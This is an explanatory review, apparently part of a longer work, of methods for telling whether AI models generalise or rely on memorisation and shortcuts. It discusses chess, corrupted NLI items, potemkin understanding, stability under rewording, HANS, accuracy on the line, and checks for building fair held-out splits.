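Each model received a chess position as a line of text and had to give the best move. A chess engine measured how much the move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. The researchers capped the loss at 1,000 and scored illegal moves as 1,000. The table shows the average loss, so lower is better. Most of the GPT figures are calculated from the averages and percentage changes in the paper.

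| Model | Familiar | Near | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 584 | 852 | 987 |
| GPT-4o | 171 | 552 | 898 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 51 | 493 | 846 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 12 | 72 | 299 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 35 | 434 | 830 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 14 | 207 | 729 |

Every model did worse as positions became less familiar. Unfamiliar positions may simply be harder, since average losses ranged from 4 to 54 across the categories even for Leela Chess Zero, a specialised engine that learned by playing against itself. Pleiss and colleagues therefore put more weight on illegal moves, because the rules are the same in every position. Leela made no illegal moves. Gemini's rate of illegal moves rose from 0.2% in familiar positions to 8.2% in near ones and 51.6% in unfamiliar ones, and Claude's rose from 2.2% to 17.0% and 72.0%. The GPT models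 without extended reasoning made illegal moves in at least 70% of unfamiliar positions.

A model may make illegal moves even if it has learned the rules. It may have misread the text that describes the board, which is easier to do when the pieces are in unusual places. Random placement may also leave the player in check more often, when only a few moves are legal. Pleiss and colleagues also counted answers without a readable move as illegal. These made up 14.4% of all Claude's answers, or nearly half of its illegal moves, although the overall pattern was the same when the researchers used a second notation. Asking the models to list the pieces on the board, or to choose from a list of legal moves, would help separate these causes.

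The paper also describes reasoning as mainly an amplifier of memorisation, but its own figures give reason to doubt this. Moderate reasoning cut GPT-5's loss by 77% in familiar positions and by 65% in unfamiliar ones. The ratio of unfamiliar to familiar loss therefore grew from about 16 to about 25, but the difference shrank from 795 to 287. GPT-5 did better in unfamiliar positions with reasoning than in near ones without it. The steepest declines in the table therefore reflect the limits of models that answer almost at once, and may not apply to models that reason at length.

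### Corrupted text

Some language models still answer questions correctly after a tester removes words that a human reader would need. They may have memorised the questions, or the remaining words may contain a shortcut. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried to find out which by testing eight language models on natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, a popular dataset for the task, words such as "not" and "never" in the hypothesis often signal a contradiction, so a model can sometimes guess the label without the premise. For ANLI, another dataset, people wrote hypotheses intended to fool strong models, which leaves fewer such clues.

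The researchers measured how much of a model's performance above chance survives:

R = 100 × (corrupted score − chance) / (clean score − chance)

Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.9% on intact MNLI items and about 68% on the items without nouns. Chance is 33.3% with three labels, so the model kept 63% of its above-chance accuracy without nouns (R = 63).

When nouns were removed, the seven models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% of their performance on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. Memorisation does not appear to explain the difference between the datasets, although MNLI is older and widely available. In one large collection of training text, the researchers found the premises of 21% of MNLI items and more than 70% of the items in ANLI's first two rounds. Only 7 of 80 comparisons between items with and without premises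 in the collection showed a reliable difference. These differences went in both directions, and 4 would be expected by chance.

For a more direct test, they built 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses for most of them, 168 in the style of MNLI and 148 with instructions to avoid MNLI's known clues. If memorisation explained the tested models' robustness, that robustness should have disappeared on both kinds.

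| Corruption | New items in MNLI's style | New items without its clues |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns removed | 50% to 75% kept | 37% to 57% kept |
| Only nouns and verbs left | 42% to 59% kept | 62% to 74% kept |

The order reverses in the second row because keeping only nouns and verbs removes words such as "not". A shortcut based on those words would produce this reversal. Without nouns, each model also kept more of its performance on the new MNLI-style items than on MNLI itself. The new items were easier, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but memorisation can explain little of the performance kept without nouns.

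The models scored 93% to 98% on intact items without the clues, so they didn't need the shortcut to get the right answer. Good performance on corrupted text shows that a model can pass a benchmark with a shortcut, but not that it needs the shortcut. A model may also already know the answer. On yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, models kept 64% to 89% of their performance with all the evidence removed, most likely because they knew the biology.

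Talman and Chatzikyriakidis acknowledge several limits. Usually only one volunteer checked each new item, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. The hypotheses without clues were also longer, so clues were not the only difference between the two styles. The search for copies would have missed paraphrases. The commercial models' training data are unknown, so the study can't rule out memorisation of MNLI.

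### Defining a concept and using it

Testers can also ask a model to do something unusual with familiar material. Definitions of a haiku are common on the web, so a model may simply recall one, but it has to apply the definition to judge whether a new poem is a haiku. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology.

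A few questions are enough to test whether a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" calls a set of questions a keystone if no one who misunderstands the concept in one of these ways could answer them all correctly. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, they can answer every question correctly without understanding the concept.

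The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The "potemkin rate" is the share of further questions about a correctly defined concept that a model gets wrong. It was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them. The paper doubles the error rate for recognition so that guessing scores 1, which means the models got about 28% of those questions wrong. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, halves all three rates, but only the recognition rate had been doubled, so the error rate for the other two tasks is 40%.

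The critic's main objection is sound, because students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and the study has no human scores for comparison. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but these don't show how often people fail on the same questions. Some labels are also debatable, since the psychology examples came from 40 Reddit posts and experts judged whether each writer showed a bias.

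In a second, automated test, models wrote questions, answered them and then graded their own answers. The average potemkin rate was 0.62, which the paper presents as a lower bound. But this rate combines mistakes in answering and in grading. Suppose a model answers correctly 85% of the time and, independently, grades correctly 85% of the time. The grade will conflict with the answer in 2 × 0.85 × 0.15, or about 26%, of cases, and doubling this gives a rate of 0.51. So ordinary errors can produce a high rate even without a bizarre grasp of the concept.

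The study remains good evidence that a correct definition is a poor predictor of correct use in models from 2024 and early 2025. It is weaker evidence that the models' errors are unlike people's.

### Stability under rewording

Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, proposed in October 2026 to do without right answers altogether. They reword a prompt without changing its meaning, for example by making it more polite, adding stray punctuation or turning a question into an instruction. Then they measure how much the model's behaviour changes on four "axes". These are properties of the model's behaviour, not of the test cases: its internal activations, the content of its answers, its confidence, and whether it mirrors the style of the prompt. If Δ(v) is the change under rewording v, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the instability for a prompt is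 the root mean square over all the rewordings:

s = √(average of Δ(v)²)

A stable model scores 0. Squaring prevents positive and negative changes from cancelling out, as they can in an average accuracy.

None of the eleven models tested on 16 prompts from each of six datasets was stable on every measure. The results for three commercial models depended considerably on the choice of measure.

| Model | Change in wording of answers | Change in meaning of answers | Mirroring |
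|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.414 | 0.056 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.312 | 0.105 | 0.005 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.505 | 0.120 | 0.061 |

Gemini had the most stable wording and GPT-5.4 the most stable meaning. Omar and colleagues concede that a change in wording may be a harmless paraphrase. They also treat mirroring as neutral, since a user may want a model to match their tone.

The larger problem is that a model's answers can stay the same under rewording and still be wrong. A model that answers "Paris" to every question is stable, as is one that recalls the same wrong answer whatever the wording. A model that relies on a shortcut can also be stable if the rewording preserves the surface features that the shortcut depends on. Rewording is better at detecting dependence on exact phrases, but even then the score needs a baseline, such as the difference between two runs of the same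 prompt. A more useful measure would count the questions that a model answers correctly in every wording.

Changes in accuracy on reworded questions can be hard to interpret. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o paraphrase 100 MMLU questions. Average accuracy across six models fell by 5 points, but GPT-4o's rose by 9. GPT-4o may be more accurate on questions in its own phrasing, but with only 100 questions the rise could also be due to chance.

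### Problems with no known answer

Testing a model on an unsolved problem rules out recall more firmly than any of these substitutes, because there is no known answer for the training data to contain. If a model proves a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to settle for decades, it can't have copied the proof unless someone had published one that experts overlooked.

Every step of a long proof has to be valid, so a model can't produce one by guessing, as it could with a yes-or-no question, or by using a rule that is only correlated with right answers. The model may have learned many of the techniques from published mathematics, as human mathematicians do, but it would still have to combine them into an argument that nobody had written. If it did, the 2024 suggestion that language models only replicate familiar reasoning steps would not hold for that model.

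Such a proof wouldn't validate the same model's scores on other benchmarks. If a model recalls the answers to a share c of the questions and solves a share a of the rest, its score is

c + (1 − c) × a

A model that scores 80% on a medical exam could have recalled none of the answers and solved 80% of the questions, or recalled 60% of the answers and solved half of the remaining questions. A model's proof of an open conjecture doesn't show which happened on the exam, or whether the exam contains clues like those in MNLI, which a capable model can still use.

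A laboratory that announces a proof found by its model need not report how many other problems the model failed to solve, so announced proofs don't give a success rate. The model that found the proof may also differ from the one on sale. Once the proof is published, later models can train on it, so the problem can't be reused to test whether a model can solve something absent from its training data.

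## How to tell whether a split measures generalisation

A split that measures generalisation gives clearly different scores to models that use different rules, and a low score on it has no simpler explanation, such as unsolvable cases or a training run that went badly. Holding cases out of training doesn't guarantee this. The held-out cases may be so similar to the training cases that a shortcut still works on them, or so hard that even the intended rule fails.

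Testers can check that a split separates different rules by trying it on models whose rules they already know from other evidence. They can get such models by planting a shortcut in the training data, or by working out the algorithm inside a small network. The other evidence keeps the check from being circular, since people usually build a shifted test to find out which rule a model uses.

### Planting several cues at once

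Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on simple pictures in which colour, shape and size all predicted the label perfectly. The test pictures combined these features in every possible way. A small blue triangle, for example, might have the size of class 1, the shape of class 2 and the colour of class 3, so the network's answer shows which feature it used.

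The researchers scored the same answers several times, each time with labels based on a different feature, such as colour or shape. With three classes, a network that uses only colour scores 100% on the colour labels and 33.3% on the shape labels, because colour and shape correspond to the same class in a third of the pictures.

Three very different network designs, each run ten times, all relied on colour more than the other cues and scored close to 100% on the colour labels. For two of them, accuracy on the other labels fell to about 33%, as expected if they used colour alone. When colour was no longer one of the cues, the networks relied on size instead.

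To get networks that relied on a feature that networks use less often, the researchers trained them on pictures with every combination of features, labelled by that feature. A shape network and a colour network both score almost perfectly on pictures like the original training set, so the ordinary test doesn't show which rule a network uses. On the mixed pictures with shape labels, the shape network scores close to 100% and the colour network about 33%.

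In a similar experiment with photographs of faces, the networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender or age, but these three features together didn't fully explain their perfect scores on the ordinary test. The networks must also have used something that nobody had labelled. A test with planted cues can therefore rule out only the shortcuts that its designers thought of.

### A hundred runs with the same ordinary score

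In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI items.

The researchers then tested every run on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to make three simple rules fail. Under the lexical overlap rule, a premise implies any hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise. Under the subsequence rule, it implies any unbroken stretch of its own words, and under the constituent rule, any complete grammatical unit within it. The lexical overlap rule correctly predicts that "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" implies "The secretaries saw the actors", but it also wrongly predicts that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor".

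| Test items | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| New MNLI items | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| Overlap rule gives the right answer | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| Overlap rule gives the wrong answer | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Of these, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Of these, passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Subsequence rule gives the wrong answer | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Constituent rule gives the wrong answer | 3% | 13% | 24% |

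Guessing would score 50% on HANS, and a model that always followed the overlap rule would score 0% where the rule is wrong. On the swapped pairs, the standard deviation between runs was 17 points. Sampling error can't explain this spread, because even with only 100 pairs the standard error would be at most 5 points. Every run also got at least 93% of the pairs right where the overlap rule works, so the better runs weren't simply answering "no" more often.

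None of the runs had mastered the grammar. Even a run with the highest score in both overlap categories would average only about 77%. Every run did so badly on the passive sentences that they can't be used to tell the runs apart.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the runs that did better on the overlap pairs as using grammatical features, and the others as treating a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. It also cites work that grouped the runs by their weights, placing two runs in the same group if a path connects their weights without a large rise in the training loss. This gave essentially the same two groups as the HANS scores. Since the grouping doesn't use those scores, the agreement is good evidence that HANS detected a real difference between the models.

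### Recovering a network's algorithm

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer added two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 113. Clocks add modulo 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network in effect turned each number into an angle, added the two angles, and chose the answer with the closest angle. On a clock, nine is at 270° and five is at 150°. These add to 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is the angle for two. The network used several circles with different spacings, which made the right answer stand out from its neighbours.

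The researchers tested this explanation by removing signals from the network. Removing those the algorithm needs ruined the network's answers, while removing others did little harm.

A high score on held-out sums shows that the network gets unfamiliar sums right, but the algorithm recovered from the network explains why. Recovering it also showed that the network first memorised the training sums, then gradually built the general algorithm while its accuracy on held-out sums was still poor. That accuracy jumped only when the network got rid of the memorised answers. While the algorithm was forming, a tester who saw only the low score would have wrongly concluded that the network had learned nothing general.

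Researchers could use networks like this one as references to check a split, but recovering the algorithm took detailed work on a tiny model and a task with well-understood mathematics. In large models, researchers can do only part of this analysis, such as reading the taxi's position from the network trained on Manhattan routes.

### Accuracy on the line

Many widely used shifted tests rank models in almost the same order as ordinary tests do. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports strong correlations between ordinary and shifted accuracy for photographs, satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras. The pattern held across network designs, training settings and amounts of data. The correlation was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for tissue images from different hospitals.

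The definition uses Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function. Accuracy is on the line if there is a constant a and a small number ε such that, for every model,

|Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) − a × Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy)| ≤ ε

The transformation stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts as much as a rise from 50% to about 61%. If a is positive, models with higher ordinary accuracy also have higher shifted accuracy.

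Methods designed for new conditions have not reliably beaten ordinary training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods on seven datasets, each with data from several sources. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best results on all seven.

These findings might mean that shortcuts seldom matter in practice and that raising ordinary accuracy is the best way to improve generalisation. They might also reflect a weakness of the tests. If ordinary accuracy almost determines shifted accuracy, two models with the same ordinary score get nearly the same shifted score, whatever rules they use, so such a test couldn't have separated McCoy's 100 runs.

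### Shifted tests that reward a shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), they call a benchmark misspecified if models that use every correlation in the training data still do well on the shifted test. Such a benchmark can't measure resistance to shortcuts, because using them doesn't hurt a model's score.

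The earlier bearing example, with one feature for the damage and another for the machine's hum, shows what a shift must do to measure generalisation. Suppose four detectors all give the damage a weight of 1 but weight the hum at 0, 1, 2 and 4. In one new factory, the hum keeps its old relation to the label in 95% of cases and reverses in the rest, while in another it keeps that relation in only 50%.

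| Weight on the hum | Ordinary test | Factory with 95% | Factory with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 96.3% | 94.0% | 73.2% |
| 2 | 98.3% | 94.6% | 61.1% |
| 4 | 98.7% | 94.2% | 53.9% |

Both factories differ from the training data, but the detectors rank almost the same at the factory with 95% as they do on the ordinary test. The detector that relies most on the hum has a generalisation gap of only 4.5 points there and beats the detector that ignores the hum by 10 points. At the factory with 50%, the ranking reverses. To reverse the ranking, a shift has to weaken the shortcut enough that relying on it causes more errors than it prevents, and moving to a new site doesn't guarantee that.

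Salaudeen and Chiou's team derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on a shortcut. They proved that when these conditions hold, "accuracy on the line" disappears, meaning that models with higher accuracy on the training distribution no longer tend to have higher accuracy on the shifted data. Most of the leading datasets they checked still showed accuracy on the line. They recommend looking for natural events that disrupt old correlations, such as a pandemic.

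*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes diversity shift, where test inputs come from a region that training didn't cover, from correlation shift, where a misleading correlation changes or reverses. A benchmark can measure performance on unfamiliar inputs well and still be a poor test of whether a model relies on a misleading correlation.

Models with higher ordinary accuracy can do better on a shifted test overall but worse on a large part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, recorded which test cases each model got right, then searched for a subset on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. For chest X-rays, they trained 1,800 models on four collections and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. The correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86 on the whole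 test but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images.

Both figures can be true because accuracy on the other 23% of the images can vary more. If one model scores 1 point lower than another on the subset but 10 points higher on the rest, its overall accuracy is still about 1.5 points higher. The subset had a higher proportion of patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs (68%, against 61% in the whole test), so a hospital that chose the model with the best average might have chosen a worse one for many of these patients.

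Because a search for negative correlations might find some by chance, the researchers chose each subset using some of the models and checked it on others. This doesn't show that the pattern would hold for new images. The images that models most often got wrong had correlations close to zero, so the subsets weren't just collections of hard cases. In a test on sketches of objects, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the images, so the problem isn't large in every benchmark. The correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls but doesn't show the size of the drop.

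*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* also found negative correlations on several real datasets, and argues that earlier studies missed them because of their methods. But a negative correlation doesn't prove that models use a shortcut. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to produce a negative correlation. Choosing a benchmark because it lacks accuracy on the line could therefore favour one with many wrong labels. Testing models whose rules are known is a more direct check.

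### New cases that training already covers

A test case can come from a category absent from training and still resemble the training data. In a 2025 study of models that predict the properties of materials, Kangming Li and colleagues created more than 700 tests, each holding out materials with, for example, a particular chemical element or crystal symmetry. Most models, including fairly simple ones built from decision trees, did well on most of the tests.

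The researchers found that in most of the tests, the test materials lay in regions of feature space that the training data already covered well. Holding out one rare-earth metal, for instance, leaves more than a dozen others with similar chemistry in the training data. In the tests where models did badly, most of the materials lay outside the covered regions. More training data or longer training helped little on these tests and sometimes made the results worse. An average over all 700 tests would therefore mostly measure interpolation and overstate the benefit of larger training sets.

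Drug design has a similar problem. In 2025, Škrinjar and colleagues tested four leading models that predict how a small molecule, called a ligand, sits in a protein. They used 2,600 structures released after the models' training cutoff. The models did well on structures similar to those in the training data, but their success fell as the similarity decreased. The researchers concluded that the models largely memorise how ligands sit. Choosing test structures by release date had excluded exact copies of the training structures, but not very similar ones.

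Graber and colleagues found related leakage the same year in a popular benchmark for predicting how strongly a ligand binds. Nearly half of the test cases closely resembled a case in the training data. When the team removed such overlaps and retrained leading models, the scores fell.

A curve of success rate against similarity to the training data is more informative than an average, because the average depends on the mix of test cases. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of cases that closely resemble a training case and 30% of the others. It scores 78% on a test where four-fifths of the cases closely resemble a training case, and 42% on one where a fifth do.

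A drop in success on unusual proteins doesn't prove memorisation, because those proteins may also be harder. A method that doesn't learn from the same structures, such as one that calculates physical forces, can serve as a control. If its success falls just as steeply, difficulty is the likelier explanation.

### Whether the training data determine the answer

A test may also require an answer that the training data don't determine. The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a version of this problem in the 1940s. Something is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, see generalisation in machine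 learning as the same problem. Their answer starts from the idea that we experience the world through distinguished features, which could be a reason to prefer "green".

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, ask that a test be fair, meaning that the training data contain enough information to work out its answers. They illustrate this with eight sentences of logic, such as "if true, then not false". The second part of each sentence contains either "not" or "just", which stands here for a word that changes nothing. An "if" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

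Changing one sentence in their training set makes it unfair. The table shows the changed set and two rules for "not" that fit it equally well.

| Sentence | Used in | If "not" reverses | If "not" always gives false |
|---|---|---|---|
| If true, then just true | Training | True | True |
| If true, then just false | Training | False | False |
| If false, then just true | Training | True | True |
| If false, then not true | Training | True | True |
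| If true, then not false | Test | True | False |
| If true, then not true | Test | False | False |
| If false, then not false | Test | True | True |
| If false, then just false | Test | True | True |

The two rules agree on every training sentence, and would still agree if the training data also included the fact that "not true" is false. They differ on one test sentence, so a model that learns the unintended rule scores 75%. Nothing in the training data contradicts that rule, because "not false" never occurs there.

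The original split is fair because it trains on "if true, then not false" instead of "if true, then just true". Its four training sentences therefore show "not" and "just" with both truth values, and "if" with all four combinations. But the learner also needs the truth value of each part. If it is given only the truth values of whole sentences, it could still learn that "not" always gives true. That rule fits the training sentences because any "if" sentence with a false first part is true.

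Geiger and colleagues base their general definition of fairness on a simple baseline learner, which is given the way each case breaks down into parts and memorises what each operation does to each input. A training set is fair if this learner then gets every case right. They applied the definition to an artificial language with more than 10²⁶ possible sentence pairs, where a model had to classify each pair as implication, contradiction or neither.

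The baseline learned this task perfectly, so missing information can't explain why four standard network designs scored only 47% to 54% on new pairs, where guessing would score 33%. One of the four had scored 98% in training. Two specialised designs, which combined the two sentences part by part, averaged 80% and 90%. When the researchers withheld the labels for the parts, all six designs failed, but the task was then unfair by their definition.

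Geiger and colleagues also judged some earlier tests unfair because those tests held out whole patterns of reasoning. Whether a split is fair depends on what its designer thinks a learner should assume. Under their strict standard, the "jump" split of SCAN is unfair because the baseline can't treat similar words alike, although people manage the equivalent task with new verbs.

An unfair test can still show which rule a model learned. ColoredMNIST is a set of handwritten digits in which colour is correlated with the label. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022), the baseline methods did well on two groups of digits with strong positive correlations and poorly on one where the correlation was reversed. Adding another positively correlated group to the data didn't solve the problem, but adding one with a reversed correlation brought the worst result much closer to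 the typical one. The poor score without that group shows that the models used colour, but it is weaker evidence against the training methods, because their data gave no indication that the correlation could reverse.

### Checks for a new split

Even a carefully built split can contain shortcuts. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeWebWorld, a benchmark that tests whether a model can decide when an automated web assistant should go ahead with an action, ask for permission or stop. The researchers kept all variants of a scenario on the same side of the split and found no duplicates across it, in wording or meaning. Yet simple probes showed that individual words, sentence templates and the type of risk still helped to predict the right decision.

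A system that combined scores from two fine-tuned models had a balanced accuracy of 96% on the main test, compared with 83% for a Llama model without this fine-tuning. The researchers also built 30 matched sets of three cases, each with one case for every decision. The combined system got all three cases right in 9% of the sets, compared with 73% for the original Llama model. Even with only 30 sets, this difference is far too large to be chance.

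The combined system also did badly on 160 cases about payments and permissions, where it nearly always chose to ask. Hu and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 35.6% on these cases. That figure is misleadingly low because it includes a zero for going ahead, which is never the right decision in this group. The average for the two decisions that are sometimes right is 53%, about the same as guessing.

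Designers can look for such problems before they publish a split:

1. **Withhold the relevant input.** Train a baseline without the information that the intended rule needs, as in the satellite study's classifiers that saw no images. If the baseline beats guessing on the shifted test, some other clue predicts the answer.
2. **Try simple shortcuts.** Train one probe on individual words or other surface features, and another that copies the answer of the most similar training case. Compare the main model with the best probe as well as with guessing. A model that beats the probes may still use their clues, so matched cases that differ only in the deciding detail are a useful addition.
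3. **Plot accuracy against similarity to the training data.** Report how many cases lie at each level of similarity, and include a control for difficulty. Choose the similarity measure before seeing the scores, since a measure picked afterwards can produce almost any curve.
4. **Estimate a ceiling.** Compare the score with that of a second model trained on the held-out kind of case, as in the tests of severity.
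5. **Repeat the training.** Use several random seeds and report every score, or at least the range.

A finite test set also adds noise to the spread between seeds. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation of its true error was only 0.21 points. Since variances add, about 93% of the variance came from the particular test cases. For the larger model, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the variance came from differences in true error.

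On a shifted test, the real differences between runs can be much larger. On HANS's swapped pairs, the standard deviation between runs was 17 points. If two equally good training methods were compared using one run each, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of 17 × √2, or 24 points. With ten runs each, it would still be about 8 points.
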